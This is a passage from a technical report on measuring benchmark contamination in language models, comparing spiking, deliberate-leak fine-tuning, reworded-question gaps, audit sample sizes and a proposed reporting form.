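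The simulations covered only exact copies. They also used the clean model's results for the uncontaminated items, which excluded spillover between items and random differences between training runs. Corrections would probably be less accurate in practice.

A developer could use spiking more directly by inserting items at several rates and fitting g(m) to the model's accuracy on them. The curve would then come from the model under test, and selecting items at random would keep differences in difficulty from biasing it. This would require far more than ten items, since detecting even a 10-point gain takes about 400 in each group.

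### Measuring the effect directly

Another approach is to leak something on purpose and measure what happens, without counting copies in a corpus. Singh did this in LeakScale, the experiment with invented programming tasks. Singh divided 2,048 tasks into two halves and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for each model and type of task. Each adapter received the answers to one half. Every task therefore had a result with the leak and a result without it:

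effect = average over all tasks of (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

Because the comparison is within each task, differences in difficulty cancel out. The 95% interval was 2.8 to 3.7 points for the smallest of the four gains and 9.9 to 11.5 points for the largest.

This is much stronger evidence that a leak caused the gain than an overlap search can provide. But a single repetition count can't show how the gain changes with the number of repetitions, and each half had only one training run per model and task type. The experiment also measured leaks during fine-tuning. The gains show how much a leak can raise a model's score, not how much contamination has raised its published score on an existing benchmark.

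Xiao and Cheng compared results on original and reworded questions instead, in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. For each model they calculated

gap = accuracy on the original questions − accuracy on reworded questions

and subtracted the same gap for a clean model. In their check on 74 models fine-tuned under known conditions, even a single pass over the test produced an average corrected gap of 6.2 points.

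They then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and on the reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both the reworded and the newly written ones. The clearest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, with advantages of 16.4 and 6.1 points.

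This is good evidence that contamination had little effect on the ranking of those models, which date from about 2024. Their scores may still have been inflated, because Xiao and Cheng measured each model against others and would miss contamination that helped all of them equally. The gap also failed to measure contamination in models that had trained on the reworded questions, averaging −9.1 points.

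### How much a reworded test misses

A more serious problem is that a model can also use a leaked answer on a reworded question. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models of 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 leaked GSM8K questions each. Relative to other questions in the benchmark, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing accuracy on the two wordings would therefore show only 6 of the 25 points.

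They estimate that such a comparison misses about 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. That interval is too wide for a developer to correct the estimate by scaling up the gap between accuracy on the leaked wording and on paraphrases. If the comparison misses 76%, a 5-point gap means about 21 points of inflation. If it misses only 50%, the same gap means 10 points, and at the top of the interval the gap can't be used to estimate inflation. For StableLM, one of the four models, accuracy rose by 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the paraphrases, so the gap had the wrong sign.

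Singh's results suggest the same problem. The average gain in LeakScale was 6.33 points on the original tasks and 6.28 on the reworded ones, so comparing the two would have shown almost no difference.

### Models with closed training data

The methods require very different kinds of access.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by exposure count | The corpus, the number of passes, and results for each item | Inflation on a particular benchmark |
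| Spiking | Control over the training data and access to token probabilities | The score without contamination |
| LeakScale | The ability to fine-tune the model | The effect of a deliberate leak |
| Original and reworded questions | The model's answers | The part of the inflation tied to the original wording |

An outsider who can only send questions to a model can use only the last method, or also LeakScale if the developer allows fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to publish their corpus could release the spiked items, which would let auditors calibrate their own tests. The auditors would still need token probabilities to compute the memorization scores.

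A closed model that passes such an audit may still be contaminated. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks and found no advantage on the original wording. Their full decision rule would have detected a 10-point advantage in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge.

The number of copies also affects what an audit can find. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting contamination:

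items needed ≈ (2.49 ÷ (α × e))²

where α is the share of the benchmark the model trained on, and e is the difference between the average scores of contaminated and clean items, in standard deviations. If the scores follow normal distributions, the Min-K%++ results for MMLU give e = 0.22 for one copy and e = 1.14 for 16. With 30% of the items contaminated, the audit needs about 1,400 items to detect single copies but only about 50 to detect 16 copies of each. Shihab and colleagues found that their formula is unreliable when it recommends small samples, so the second figure is only a rough guide. A successful audit would also show that contamination exists, not how much it raised the score.

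### What to report

Existing reporting forms have no field for copy counts. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) propose a form with four fields: subgroup results, the test setup, contamination controls and whether others can regenerate the test. When two outside coders applied a related checklist to 38 model reports, benchmark papers and evaluations, only 5% of the documents fully described their controls for test items in the training data.

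The form has a useful rule that "unknown" is a valid answer if a reason is given. Angulo and colleagues distinguish between information nobody outside the developer could verify, information the evaluator didn't check, and information the developer is withholding. The same rule would work for copy counts, and an outsider testing a closed model should report them as unknown rather than zero.

A report that uses counts should state the unit, the rule for near-copies, the number of passes, the distribution of counts and any curve used. It should also give the estimate with and without single copies. For the 1,000-item example, the entries could be:

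| Information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | A whole question with its answer; separate counts for questions alone |
| Near-copy rule | Passages sharing at least 80% of their 7-character sequences with the item count as copies |
| Passes | One over every source; no copies in later training stages |
| Exposure counts | 600 items with 0, 300 with 1, 80 with 12, and 20 with 144 |
| Curve | None for the main estimate; the exponential curve gives 4.9 points |
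| Inflation, all copied items | 4.4 points (95% interval 2.0 to 6.8) |
| Inflation, without single copies | 3.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 4.3) |

If the developer also publishes the count and result for each item, readers can adjust for difficulty themselves and check whether a different curve changes the estimate.
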